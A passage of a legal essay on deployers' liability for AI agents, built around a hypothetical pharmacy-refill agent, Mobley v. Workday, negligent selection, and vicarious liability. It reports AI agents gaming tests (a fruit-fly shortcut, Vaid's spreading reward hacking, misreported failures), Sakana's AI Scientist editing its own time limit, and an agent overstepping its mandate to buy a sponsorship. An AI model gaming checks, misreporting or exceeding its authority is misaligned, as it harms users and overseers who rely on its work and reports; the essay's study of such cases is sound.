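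The federal employment statutes Mobley relied on apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer. He argued that Workday was such an agent because employers had delegated part of their hiring to it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal trial court for northern California, allowed that theory to proceed. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and, according to Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency. The remaining claims concern disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to.

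Lin reasoned that Workday's software, as Mobley described it, was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than mechanically applying employers' criteria. She saw nothing in the statutes that distinguished between delegating work to an automated agent and delegating it to a live human. But the agent she allowed Mobley to sue was Workday, the corporation, so she did not have to decide whether software can be a legal person.

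The question of control still arises. A company in Workday's position can argue that it is an independent contractor, not an agent, because employers cannot direct or monitor its decision rules. Chang replies that a principal needs only the right to control its agent, however rarely it uses that right. Workday's customers can end the contract, reconfigure features, audit the results and override individual decisions.

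This is a good answer under the discrimination statutes, but it would help less if a victim wanted to hold the customer vicariously liable in tort. A federal appeals court that Chang cites contrasted the "minimal level of control" that makes someone an agent with the much more intrusive control that makes an agent an employee. So a developer could be its customer's agent and still be an independent contractor. For the injured patient, *Mobley* offers some support for suing the developer directly, but little for holding the chain liable for the developer's mistakes.

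A later ruling in the case makes the vendor's own conduct still more central. In June 2026, Lin considered Workday's argument that its liability under California's employment discrimination law must depend on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she rejected it. Under a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court, an employer's agent is directly liable for the regulated activities it carries out on the employer's behalf.

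The parties are now disputing whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary permission for a collective action on the age claim, and more than 15,000 people have since joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up that group and to refuse permission for nationwide class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated.

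Workday also says that each customer turns on and configures the features, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It argues that a court could therefore decide only job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. The developer of a refill agent would have a similar argument if the chain had written the agent's instructions and a pharmacist could have stopped the refill. The argument would be much weaker if the agent came with fixed settings and sent out refills without review.

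### Developers as shadow principals

Both mappings assume that we can tell whose work the agent is doing. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that this is harder than it looks, because an agent acts on behalf of its user while its developer keeps a "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over what it does. Lee calls developers the agent's shadow principals and thinks agency law does not yet have adequate tools for dealing with them.

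For example, the chain might tell its agent to hold any refill whose dose has changed. The developer then updates the model, and the new version treats small changes as typing errors and lets them through, even though the chain's instruction is the same. If the agent is the contractor, the chain now has a different contractor from the one it chose, but if the developer is the contractor, the chain has the same one, whose methods have changed without the chain's knowledge.

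Courts have some experience with workers who answer to two businesses. The jury in *Lipe* regarded the driver as C.H. Robinson's borrowed employee, although another company had sent him out. But a driver can testify about who gave him which instructions, whereas a developer may influence an AI agent through training that the deployer never sees. That makes it much harder to establish whose direction the agent was following. Lee would adapt the existing tools of agency law to this problem rather than abandon them.

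Cheong and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that agency law assumes a principal and an agent, whereas many parties may shape what an AI agent does: the model's trainer and host, the application developer, the tool providers and the user. The law also expects an agent to be loyal, careful and obedient and to keep its principal informed. Human agents have reason to comply because they could lose money, reputation or freedom, but an AI agent has none of these to lose. Even if a court could order it to pay damages, the order would not make it more careful.

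These are good reasons not to treat software as a legal agent, but they are weaker objections to negligent selection, which is meant to influence the hirer and works even if the threat of a lawsuit has no effect on the thing hired. The number of companies involved is a more serious problem. The pharmacy chain may have chosen its supplier carefully and know nothing about the firm that trained the underlying model. Cheong and colleagues do not think those companies should escape liability. They favour placing it on whoever can best manage the risk, and suggest strict liability for some kinds of harm and shifting the burden of proof to defendants when they hold the evidence.

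Kolt makes more use of agency law, as do Desai and Riedl, but they do not ask courts to apply it directly to AI agents either. Kolt uses it to identify problems, such as an agent that knows more than its principal or passes work on to other agents. Desai and Riedl treat it as a list of harms to avoid and goals for engineers to meet. For instance, they would draw on the duty of loyalty and the rules on conflicts of interest when training models. They worry that talking about software as if it were a human agent could lead to legal personhood for software, which could shield the companies behind it from liability.

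They disagree most clearly about oversight. Kolt doubts that traditional monitoring can keep up with agents that work at great speed and scale. Desai and Riedl point out that engineers can restrict what an agent does through APIs, the interfaces programs use to send each other requests, and that software can be easier to monitor than people. Such restrictions work well for some mistakes. For example, a pharmacy chain's dispensing system could reject every request above a drug's maximum dose. But it would not catch a dose that is normal for most patients and dangerous for a particular one, so the chain would still need to know how often the agent makes that kind of mistake.

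## What would a careful deployer check before choosing an AI agent?

In *Recognizing Operators' Duties to Properly Select and Supervise AI Agents*, Zuroff (2023) proposes that anyone who operates an AI agent should have a legal duty to select and supervise it properly, much as employers must take care over whom they hire and keep on. A pharmacy chain, for example, would have to check how often an agent gets doses wrong, since it can't find out any other way. At the time, Canadian reformers wanted to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. Zuroff thinks these duties would complement that right and might do more to hold operators to account.

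A duty to select carefully makes foreseeability easier for victims to prove. In an ordinary negligence claim, the patient has to show that the pharmacy chain could reasonably have anticipated the harm. The chain can reply that nobody could have predicted how the agent would misread that prescription, and with a large neural network that may well be true. The duty to select carefully concerns an earlier and more general risk. An employer that hires a truck driver without checking for a licence can foresee a crash without knowing where it will happen. Likewise, a chain can foresee that an agent nobody has tried on refills will get some doses wrong, even if it can't tell which ones.

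*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the Journal of Tort Law, makes the related argument that courts would misallocate responsibility if they excused a developer because the exact path to the injury was novel or obscure. Under either argument, the patient must still prove causation by connecting the wrong dose to a weakness that proper checks would have exposed.

Gabison and Xian distinguish negligent hiring from negligent supervision, which means failing to monitor or control an agent after taking it on. If the chain's refill agent delegates the reading of doctors' notes to another agent, they would usually treat this as a supervision question, because the chain itself selected only the first agent. They also expect supervision to increase with the danger, so an agent that designs a public library and orders the building materials needs more of it than one that books a holiday.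 They warn that if a system is too opaque for anyone to explain what went wrong, a court may infer carelessness from the injury alone. A chain can more easily resist that inference if it has good records of its checks.

### Defining the job

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that the law should regulate the choice to use AI, as well as how organisations design and train it. So before comparing products, a pharmacy chain that wants an agent to handle refills should write down why it wants one, what the agent will do, and how a mistake could hurt someone. For example, patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking the same dose daily can kill them. The chain might let an agent renew unchanged prescriptions for blood pressure tablets but send every methotrexate refill to a pharmacist.

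The deployer records this step in a dated list of tasks and hazards, which a senior pharmacist signs before the purchase. The approval covers only the listed tasks. Gabison and Xian note that the same agent may suit one task and not another, so approval for refills would not extend to new prescriptions.

### Reading the developer's evidence

Developers publish a lot about their models, but little of it is about any one customer's work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. A pharmacist can learn from these results that the newer model is better at using software, but not how often it misreads a dose.

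Combined scores can also hide differences that matter to a buyer. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks down an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but 164 to 167 on software engineering. Some benchmarks are also unsound. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in its latest reviews Epoch verified one benchmark, found flaws in three, and had too little information to judge four more.

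The chain should therefore ask the developer in writing for unpublished information, including error rates on medical records and known failures. Developers can have reasons to hide bad results, so the chain should test more if the answer is evasive. It should also search for past incidents. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, wants deployers to report major failures and near misses to a central database, as the US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of harm from drugs. Once a failure had appeared there often enough, deployers could not use ignorance of it as a defence. An agent's bad incident history could then count against its deployer much as the carrier's "conditional" safety rating might count against the broker in *Montgomery*.

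The chain's questions, the developer's replies and a dated incident search would together show that it did this.

### Testing on real refills

The most useful test uses the chain's own past refills, for which pharmacists already know the right answer. The chain should add awkward cases, such as misplaced decimal points and sudden changes of dose. It should also run each case several times and vary the wording, because Gabison and Xian warn that a language model may behave differently when a request is repeated or reworded.

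An agent can score well on a test without doing the task properly. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on fruit fly data. One task was to calculate each fly's average speed with a light on and with it off, and then average the results across the group. One agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

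A refill agent could do something similar by copying whatever dose the patient received last time. It would score very well on past refills because most doses don't change, but it would fail when a doctor lowered one. The chain therefore needs to report results for changed doses separately.

Even if an agent makes no mistakes in *n* representative test cases, the chain can be 95 percent confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 perfect refills, the rate could still be close to 1 in 1,000, which would mean up to 1,000 wrong doses a year for a chain that handles a million refills annually. Testing can expose an agent that is bad at the job, but showing that fatal errors are rare takes a very large test.

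The test report should state the model version, the instructions and settings, the test cases, and the number of errors by severity. It should also name the person who judged the results good enough and give their reasons.

### Permissions, monitoring and updates

Because some errors will get through testing, the chain has to limit the damage they can do. It might let the agent propose refills but not edit prescriptions. It should enforce these limits in software that the agent cannot change. Passi and Singh describe a test in which the company Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", an agent for automating research, tried to edit its code to extend a time limit on its experiments. The chain can document this step by keeping the access settings and a log of every change to them.

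Monitoring is hard because agents produce far more text than anyone can read. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, in a log of 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Asking an agent to explain itself afterwards isn't enough, because its account may be incomplete or wrong. The chain would do better to have pharmacists fully recheck a random sample each week and to watch for sudden changes in how many refills they reject. Passi and Singh recommend that deployers adopt an agent only if they have secured access to the relevant logs, and that they decide in advance who may stop it. The chain could use the weekly samples and a log of errors, including what it did about each one, as evidence of its monitoring.

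When the developer updates the model, the earlier results no longer describe the product the chain uses. Htin argues for a continuing duty of care and points to US medical device rules, which let a manufacturer set out in advance which modifications it plans and how it will validate them. Htin applies this mainly to developers. A deployer can do the equivalent by keeping its test cases and rerunning them before a new version handles live refills. It should also rerun them when it changes the agent's instructions or connects it to new software, and record the results in a version history. A chain can't do this without knowing when its supplier changes the model, so it should ask for notice of updates before it buys.

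A decision to reject an agent can also go out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results from the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare agents' work on real freelance projects with a professional's. The best agent matched the professional on 2.5 percent of projects when the index came out in October 2025, and on 15.8 percent by July 2026. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

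### How well published results predict work

A careful deployer would check more than benchmark scores, which don't reliably predict performance on the job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. But when Epoch graded their work by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. No model fully met the standard on any task.

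An average of 65 percent is worse than it may sound. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of the previous round, says that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of those pieces of work if a person had submitted them. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too little room to answer, so 22 percent of runs produced nothing. It then presented the failures as a finding about those models. A refill agent would make the same kind of mistake if it failed to load a patient's medication list and concluded that the patient took no other medicines.

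The two leading models in that October round, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both scored 65 percent. Only one of the two developers improved much on that score with its next version, although the two rounds may not be strictly comparable. This somewhat supports retesting after every update, including one that the developer advertises as an improvement.

Epoch's tasks are few and come from a research organisation, so its ranking may not hold elsewhere. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including biology and law. The two results need not conflict, because the tasks differed. Neither test covers dispensing, so a pharmacy would have no good reason to follow either ranking. Published results can help a deployer draw up a shortlist, but they are weak evidence that a particular agent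 is fit for a particular job.

### Agents that work in teams

Even a test on the deployer's own cases may not predict how an agent will behave among other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

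Among agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's submissions. Of the agents that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheating, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Most of these experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, but other models reacted the same way to a single accepted cheat. GPT-4.1's cheating rate, for example, rose from 9 to 86 percent.

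An AI reviewer rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. A small change in the instructions also mattered. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This suggests that a deployer can reduce the risk by choosing well. However, Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so the results do not show how often such cheating happens in ordinary business use.

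Still, a deployer that vets one agent in isolation could face serious consequences. Suppose the pharmacy chain tests a single agent, finds that it hardly ever skips a safety check, and then runs fifty copies with a shared log of completed refills. One copy ticks the box confirming that it compared the dose with the doctor's note, although it didn't. The dispensing software accepts the refill because the box is ticked, and other copies start ticking the box without making the comparison. An injured patient could argue that the chain never tested the fifty-copy system it deployed.

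That argument is sound in principle, because reasonable care in selection depends on the intended use. Whether it would succeed in court depends partly on timing. A judge would hardly expect a pharmacy to have read a new paper about programming in the month it appeared. A supplier that sells teams of agents has less excuse for not knowing about it, and the chain could have asked the supplier whether it tested the agents as a team. As similar findings accumulate, deployers will find it harder to claim they could not have known. The patient would still need logs showing that the wrong dose came from a copied shortcut.

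The precautions are not very expensive. The chain can plant a bad refill in the log and test the whole team. It can stop agents from seeing one another's work, since refills rarely require them to. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes tests hidden from the agents. Starting a fresh conversation for each batch may also help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but the effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

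### Small deployers and certificates

A pharmacy with one owner and two employees can't inspect a model's training or run fifty agents in a laboratory, so one could fairly object that these steps suit large chains. Gabison and Xian acknowledge that the risk of liability for careless selection and supervision may deter some deployments.

Deployers can test an agent on their own work without access to the model. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a method that a small organisation can use, which is to pick tasks that people there regularly do, see how well AI does them, and check again from time to time. A pharmacist could test an agent on 300 old refills over a few evenings. Even if it made no errors, the 3/*n* rule means its true error rate could still be nearly 1 in 100, so the owner should keep approving refills personally or rely on larger tests by a trade association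 or insurer. The law already makes some allowance for deployers with less expertise, since section 411 expects less of an inexperienced hirer, but a pharmacist can recognise a dangerous dose without understanding neural networks.

Relying on somebody else's tests creates the opposite danger, that deployers will collect certificates instead of choosing carefully. Htin would have courts treat compliance with any widely recognised standard as initial evidence of reasonable care, and cites a Texas statute that protects developers who follow a federal framework for managing AI risk. The advantage is that companies would know in advance what they must do. But a company can manage its risks in an orderly way and still sell an agent that is bad at refills. The chain should treat a certificate of good management as one part of the developer's evidence, not as a reason to skip testing. The jury in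 *Lipe* found the broker negligent even though it pointed to its carrier's "Satisfactory" rating.

### The pharmacist who clicks "approve"

Having a person approve the agent's work, as many deployers would, may not resolve all of these worries. Tschider (2024) cautions against expecting people to challenge, interrupt or supervise AI. Htin supports this with a 2016 study in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. Although the robot had malfunctioned earlier, every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of using a clearly marked safe one. People also lose concentration when they watch a machine that is usually right. Passi and Singh point out that this can make a very reliable agent harder to supervise than an unreliable one.

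The supervisor may then take the blame for a failure that other people made likely. In 2018, a self-driving Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its system failed to classify her correctly. Uber settled with her family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme, with negligent homicide. Htin calls a person in this position a "liability sponge", as do Passi and Singh.

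Passi and Singh argue that supervisors can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the system, can see clearly what it is doing, and have real control over it. A pharmacist who has to approve 600 refills in a shift, with a few seconds for each, has none of these to any useful degree. Her approval should count for little as evidence that the pharmacy chain took care, and for even less if she has no authority to stop the agent when it behaves oddly.

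Human review can still be useful. Htin suggests slowing people down, for instance by having a judge write out the reasons for a sentence before seeing a computer's risk score. For the riskiest medicines, a pharmacist could enter the dose she expects before the agent's answer appears. Htin also thinks deployers should train staff on how their systems fail. The chain could plant wrong doses among the refills awaiting approval and record how many its pharmacists catch. A court could learn much more from that catch rate than from a policy requiring a human to review every refill.

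### Choosing on price

Kan and colleagues write that Claude Fable 5.2 is already not worth its cost for many tasks. A deployer that picks a cheaper model is not necessarily careless and may lose nothing on routine work, but choosing mainly on price is a problem.

Htin analyses negligence with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

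B < P × L

Suppose the better of two refill agents costs the chain an extra $100,000 a year. On a million refills, the cheaper one would injure five more patients, at an average loss of $60,000 each. The expected extra harm is $300,000, so by this test the chain should pay for the better agent. If the cheaper agent would injure only one more patient, the expected extra harm is $60,000, and the chain may reasonably choose the cheaper agent.

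The chain won't know these figures when it buys. A difference of five injuries in a million refills would almost never show up in a test of 3,000 refills, and a court should not blame a buyer for missing what no reasonable test could have revealed. But a large chain may notice the difference after a year or two of monitoring. If it then keeps the cheaper agent without adding safeguards, a patient will have a much stronger case over that decision than over the original purchase.

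## Should a deployer answer for an AI agent as an employer does for an employee?

When one of the pharmacy chain's own pharmacists negligently dispenses a wrong dose, the chain owes the patient damages even if it hired, trained and supervised her well. Several legal scholars would apply the same rule when an AI agent makes the mistake. Testing the agent could then spare the chain from paying damages only by preventing injuries, because it would not be a defense once a patient was harmed.

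### How far an employee's job extends

*A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) lists three elements that make an employer liable under respondeat superior: a tort, committed by an employee, in the course of employment. The employee is also liable, so the victim can sue either one, and an employer that pays can in principle recover the money from the employee.

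Many of the difficult cases concern the scope of employment. Courts traditionally distinguish a detour from a frolic. If a delivery driver goes a few streets out of his way to buy lunch and hits a cyclist, he is on a detour, and his employer will probably have to pay. If he takes the van to another city for a weekend with friends, he is on a frolic, and his employer is not vicariously liable for a crash there. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which places an act outside the scope of employment when it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any of the employer's purposes.

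Even so, an employer can be liable for conduct it never authorised. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken member of the US Coast Guard turned some wheels on the wall of a drydock for no apparent reason, causing his ship to fall against the dock and damage it. The government had to pay, although his act did not benefit it. Sailors regularly crossed the drydock drunk, so the federal appeals court treated the damage as a characteristic risk of running a ship. The court added that the government would not have been liable if he had damaged property in the street on his way back.

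In 1999, the Supreme Court of Canada drew a similar line in two sexual abuse cases. In *Bazley v. Curry*, it held a residential care home liable for an employee who abused children there, because the home had given him the intimate authority of a parent. In *Jacobi v. Griffiths*, it held a children's club not liable for its programme director. His job involved group activities in public, and to abuse the children, he had to entice them to his home. As Huberman explains, an employer is liable only if it significantly increased the risk by putting that person in that job. The employer need not have been careless, or able to foresee the particular wrong.

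### Why employers pay

Lawyers usually give four reasons for making employers pay for harm their employees cause: employers control the work, they benefit from it, they can pay the damages or insure against them, and liability discourages them from doing too much of a dangerous activity. These reasons do not all apply equally well to AI agents.

A deployer has only part of the control over an AI agent that an employer has over its staff. An employer can train its staff, reward good work and dismiss careless workers, and liability encourages it to do so. A pharmacy chain that deploys an agent can choose and restrict it, but the developer does most of the training. Kolt also warns that incentives and enforcement may not work on AI agents as they do on people. The chain still responds to the prospect of paying damages, however, and it can switch to a better agent.

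The argument from benefit applies fully, since the chain deploys the agent to save money. The argument from ability to pay is stronger than it is for an employee, because a careless pharmacist may have savings or insurance, whereas AI agents are inherently insolvent, as Lior (2024) points out in *Holding AI Accountable*. A large chain can buy insurance and spread the cost across its customers, which a pharmacy with one owner may find harder.

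The last reason is that liability affects how much work the chain gives to the agent. Suppose negligent mistakes by its pharmacists cost the chain an average of 20 cents per refill in damages. An AI agent makes equally harmful mistakes equally often, and costs 10 cents more per refill than the pharmacists before damages. If the chain must pay for the agent's mistakes too, it keeps its pharmacists. If it doesn't have to pay for them because it chose the agent carefully, the agent costs it 10 cents less per refill. The chain would then replace its pharmacists with an agent that is more expensive to run and no safer, and injured patients would bear the 20 cents per refill.

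Huberman objects that the same asymmetry is unfair, because someone who performs a task personally may be liable for an accident but can avoid liability by deploying a machine instead. This seems a better reason to extend the rule than control is, because it holds even if the chain can do little to make the agent more careful.

### An agent that is not a person

*AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) reaches the employer's rule by comparing AI with other things that people answer for. Calling AI a product leaves out its unpredictability. Calling it an animal raises the question of whether it is tame or wild, and animals, unlike AI, do not exist to carry out tasks that people design. Comparing it to a child suggests that it will grow up and take responsibility for itself. Lior argues that in each analogy a person or company directs something that cannot pay for the harm it does, and that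 agency law describes this arrangement directly.

The American Law Institute's comment that computer programs are at present only instruments conflicts with the analogy between an AI agent and an employee, and Lior would amend the comment if courts accepted the analogy. This would not make the software a legal person. Lior considers legal personhood for AI premature and worries that imposing obligations on AI would lead to giving it rights.

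A harder problem is that the employer's rule first requires the employee to have committed a tort. Software cannot commit one because it is not a legal person, which is why the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejected vicarious liability for AI. Huberman proposes a new legal category, the "pure legal agent", which has no rights or duties of its own but whose actions can make its deployer liable.

A court would look at the machine's outward behaviour and ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been negligent. If a self-driving car misses a stop sign and hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether a reasonable driver would have noticed the sign, and it does not need to inspect the car's software. Huberman compares this with playing chess against a computer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that it is easiest to predict the computer's next move by assuming it wants to win, rather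 than by working through its code. Huberman acknowledges that treating the machine as an actor is a legal fiction, but notes that negligence law already judges people by an objective standard of conduct, not by their state of mind.

The fiction would help the injured patient a good deal. She would have to prove that a careful pharmacist would not have dispensed 25 milligrams instead of 2.5, which another pharmacist could explain to a jury. She would not need the developer's training records or the chain's purchasing file. But the fiction would not make the chain liable for every injury. If the doctor's office had entered a wrong but plausible dose that a careful pharmacist would also have dispensed, the agent's conduct would not count as a tort.

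O'Keefe et al. (2025) would go further and impose legal duties directly on AI agents. They argue that the leading systems can already read and reason about laws. An agent with legal duties could breach them, and that breach might supply the missing element without Huberman's fiction. Both proposals would change the law substantially, and an English court is unlikely to make either change on its own. An American court has more room to develop its state's common law, but it would still have to depart from the Institute's comment.

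### When an agent leaves its job

The difference between a detour and a frolic depends on what the employee was trying to do. That test is hard to apply to AI agents, and the scholars who would use employment law disagree about how to adapt it.

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) would treat an agent that abandons its assigned objective as being on a "computational frolic". The user would then have no vicarious liability, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. Yao's main example is a companion chatbot that gradually starts to encourage a vulnerable user to harm himself, although nobody told it to. A court would examine the agent's log for a chain of steps connecting the user's goal to the harmful act, and would treat the act as a frolic if there was none.

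An agent can exceed its instructions without going on a frolic. Yao cites a March 2026 newspaper report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The sponsorship was a way of getting into Davos, so Yao classes it as an unauthorised means to an authorised end.

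Yao would not automatically hold Heyneman liable for the sponsorship either. A user who sets a goal and lets the agent choose the means is like the client of an independent contractor, not like an employer. Under Yao's proposal, that user is therefore not vicariously liable, whether the agent pursues the goal by its own methods or abandons it. The proposal takes mainly the exception that releases the employer from respondeat superior, though a user who knowingly gave the agent very broad authority could still be negligent.

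Lior takes the opposite position in a 2024 article, arguing that AI agents "have no frolics to engage in" because they exist only to carry out the tasks people give them, so their principal is liable for everything they do.

Lior is right that an agent drifting from its task differs from an employee on a frolic. The van driver's employer escapes liability because the driver is spending the weekend on his own pleasures. An agent that drifts has no private interests to pursue, and its deployer started it running for the deployer's own benefit. Releasing the deployer when the agent is most erratic would also give the deployer less reason to supervise it. But Lior's rule has no limit, and it would make the chain pay for harm with almost no connection to refills.

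Huberman's test lies between them and follows *Bushey* and *Bazley*. A deployer is liable if the harm is among the characteristic risks of using the machine for its task. A deployer of a self-driving car would therefore answer for its driving errors. But suppose the car experiments with ways to save energy and starts its engine in a closed garage to recharge the battery, and the fumes kill a passenger. Huberman thinks this may fall outside the scope of deployment. The example shows a weakness in the test, because the death plainly results from giving the car the freedom to experiment.

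Ramakrishnan gives a harder case, in which a user sends an AI agent onto the web to buy party supplies and the agent defrauds a stranger in an unrelated interaction. If the fraud had concerned the supplies, a court could plausibly treat it as part of the agent's job. Since it did not, Ramakrishnan thinks holding the user liable would strain the doctrine badly, and the stranger might get no compensation.

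A court that followed *Bushey* might have less difficulty, because it could ask whether sending such agents onto the web significantly increases the risk that they will defraud strangers. If shopping agents often did this, the risk would be as characteristic of them as drunkenness was of the sailors. The stranger's claim would be much weaker if one agent did it once, for reasons nobody could reconstruct. The court would have to rely on incident records, which are better evidence than any theory about whether software can go on a frolic.

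If the pharmacy chain's agent makes an ordinary mistake, such as sending out a wrong dose, it is doing its job badly, and any of these tests except Yao's would put the mistake within the scope of its work. Under Yao's test, the chain could argue that it had only set a goal, or that the agent had stopped trying to fill prescriptions correctly and started trying to clear the queue. The agent's log would then be vital evidence, and the chain or the developer would control it. Yao recognises the danger that a defendant could withhold or edit the log, and would let courts draw conclusions against a defendant whose logs are missing or selective.

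### Why a careful agent is not always a safe system

Ramakrishnan's other objections mostly concern holding developers vicariously liable for their models, but some apply to deployers too. One is that the rule would reward companies for making the agent behave carefully even when another precaution would protect people better.

Suppose a developer has a model that can help with cyberattacks. It could train the model to refuse requests that look malicious, or it could leave the model willing to help but check users' identities before giving them access. Even if the identity checks would prevent more harm, a vicariously liable developer has some reason to prefer the refusals. If a criminal got past the identity checks, the model would have helped despite clear warning signs, and a court might find the model negligent. If a criminal tricked a model trained to refuse, the court might find that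 the model had been as careful as a reasonable person.

The pharmacy chain could face a similar choice between training the agent to question odd doses and installing a separate program that blocks dangerous doses after the agent has approved them. Suppose that with the training, ten patients a year are injured, but in eight of those cases the agent asked sensible questions and received misleading answers. With the program, four are injured, but each time the agent approved a dose that a careful pharmacist would have questioned. A chain that answers only for its agent's "negligence" pays for two injuries with the training and four with the program, so it saves money by choosing the training, even though six more patients are injured each year.

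Ordinary negligence law would correct some of this. The eight uncompensated patients could argue that the chain itself should have installed the blocking program, and if they proved it, the saving would disappear. A court could also judge the agent and the program together as a single worker. Ramakrishnan considers a similar approach for a developer that offers several chatbots and finds it strained. The approach seems more natural for a chain that bought the agent and the program to do one job. But the court would then be judging the chain's whole dispensing system, which is close to an ordinary negligence inquiry.

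Vicarious liability also misses cases in which the company is at fault but its agent acted reasonably. Ramakrishnan imagines a chatbot that tells someone a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the chatbot made up the answer, a court could find the chatbot negligent. If it took the answer from a faulty database that its developer had supplied, trusting the database may have been reasonable, and the developer would escape vicarious liability despite being at fault. A pharmacy chain that gave its refill agent out-of-date medication lists would be in the same position. These examples are good reasons to keep negligence claims alongside vicarious liability, but weaker reasons to reject vicarious liability altogether, since respondeat superior already coexists with claims for an employer's own carelessness.

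### What would make a model negligent

Huberman's approach requires a court to decide whether a machine acted unreasonably. Ramakrishnan accepts that this will sometimes be possible, for instance when a model weighs an obvious risk badly. But a diagnostic model may produce an answer with no reasoning that a court could follow. Huberman would reply that the reasoning does not matter, because a court need only compare the answer with what a competent doctor would have said. That comparison works for an obvious blunder, but less well where competent doctors disagree and a court would normally look at how the doctor reached the diagnosis.

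Ramakrishnan cites several works, including Mihailis Diamantis's *Reasonable AI* (2025), for a statistical test of negligence. Under this test, a system is negligent if it performs worse than a suitable baseline, such as the error rate of careful doctors making the same diagnosis. If careful pharmacists sent out a dangerous dose once in 50,000 refills, an agent that did so once in 40,000 would be negligent, and one that did so once in 100,000 would not.

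The baseline lets a court avoid looking inside the model, but it changes what negligence means. A pharmacist with an excellent record is still negligent if she ignores an obvious tenfold overdose. If a court looked only at overall error rates, the better of the two agents could make the same mistake without making the chain liable. Under Huberman's test, the court would judge the particular act, and the patient would have a claim. The choice of test could therefore matter most for good agents, whose remaining mistakes may still be obvious ones.

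Ramakrishnan replies that the comparison becomes circular. Once nearly all competent doctors use the same model for a certain diagnosis, their error rate is the model's error rate. The model is then measured against its own performance, so its errors never count as negligence, however many patients they harm. An injured patient would have to prove that her own doctor had been careless.

A court could avoid this circularity by continuing to use the human error rate from before the model spread, but that standard would become too lenient as the technology improved. It could instead compare the model with other AI systems, though Ramakrishnan doubts that there is a principled way to choose them. The comparison might include only models with the same architecture, the same computing power, or the same job, and it might cover the model alone or also the software that another company has built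 around it.

These questions are hardest for general-purpose agents. Ramakrishnan's example is a home assistant that malfunctions and burns the house down, and there is no obvious group of people or machines to compare it with. Refills are easier because the task is narrow, pharmacists usually know the right answer, and a court can ask how often other products get it wrong. An agent that made twice as many dangerous mistakes as a rival at the same price would look careless even if no pharmacist still did the work by hand. So the circularity is a serious objection to making vicarious liability the general rule for AI, but a much weaker objection to applying it to an agent with one well-defined job.

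### Fraud and wrongful detention

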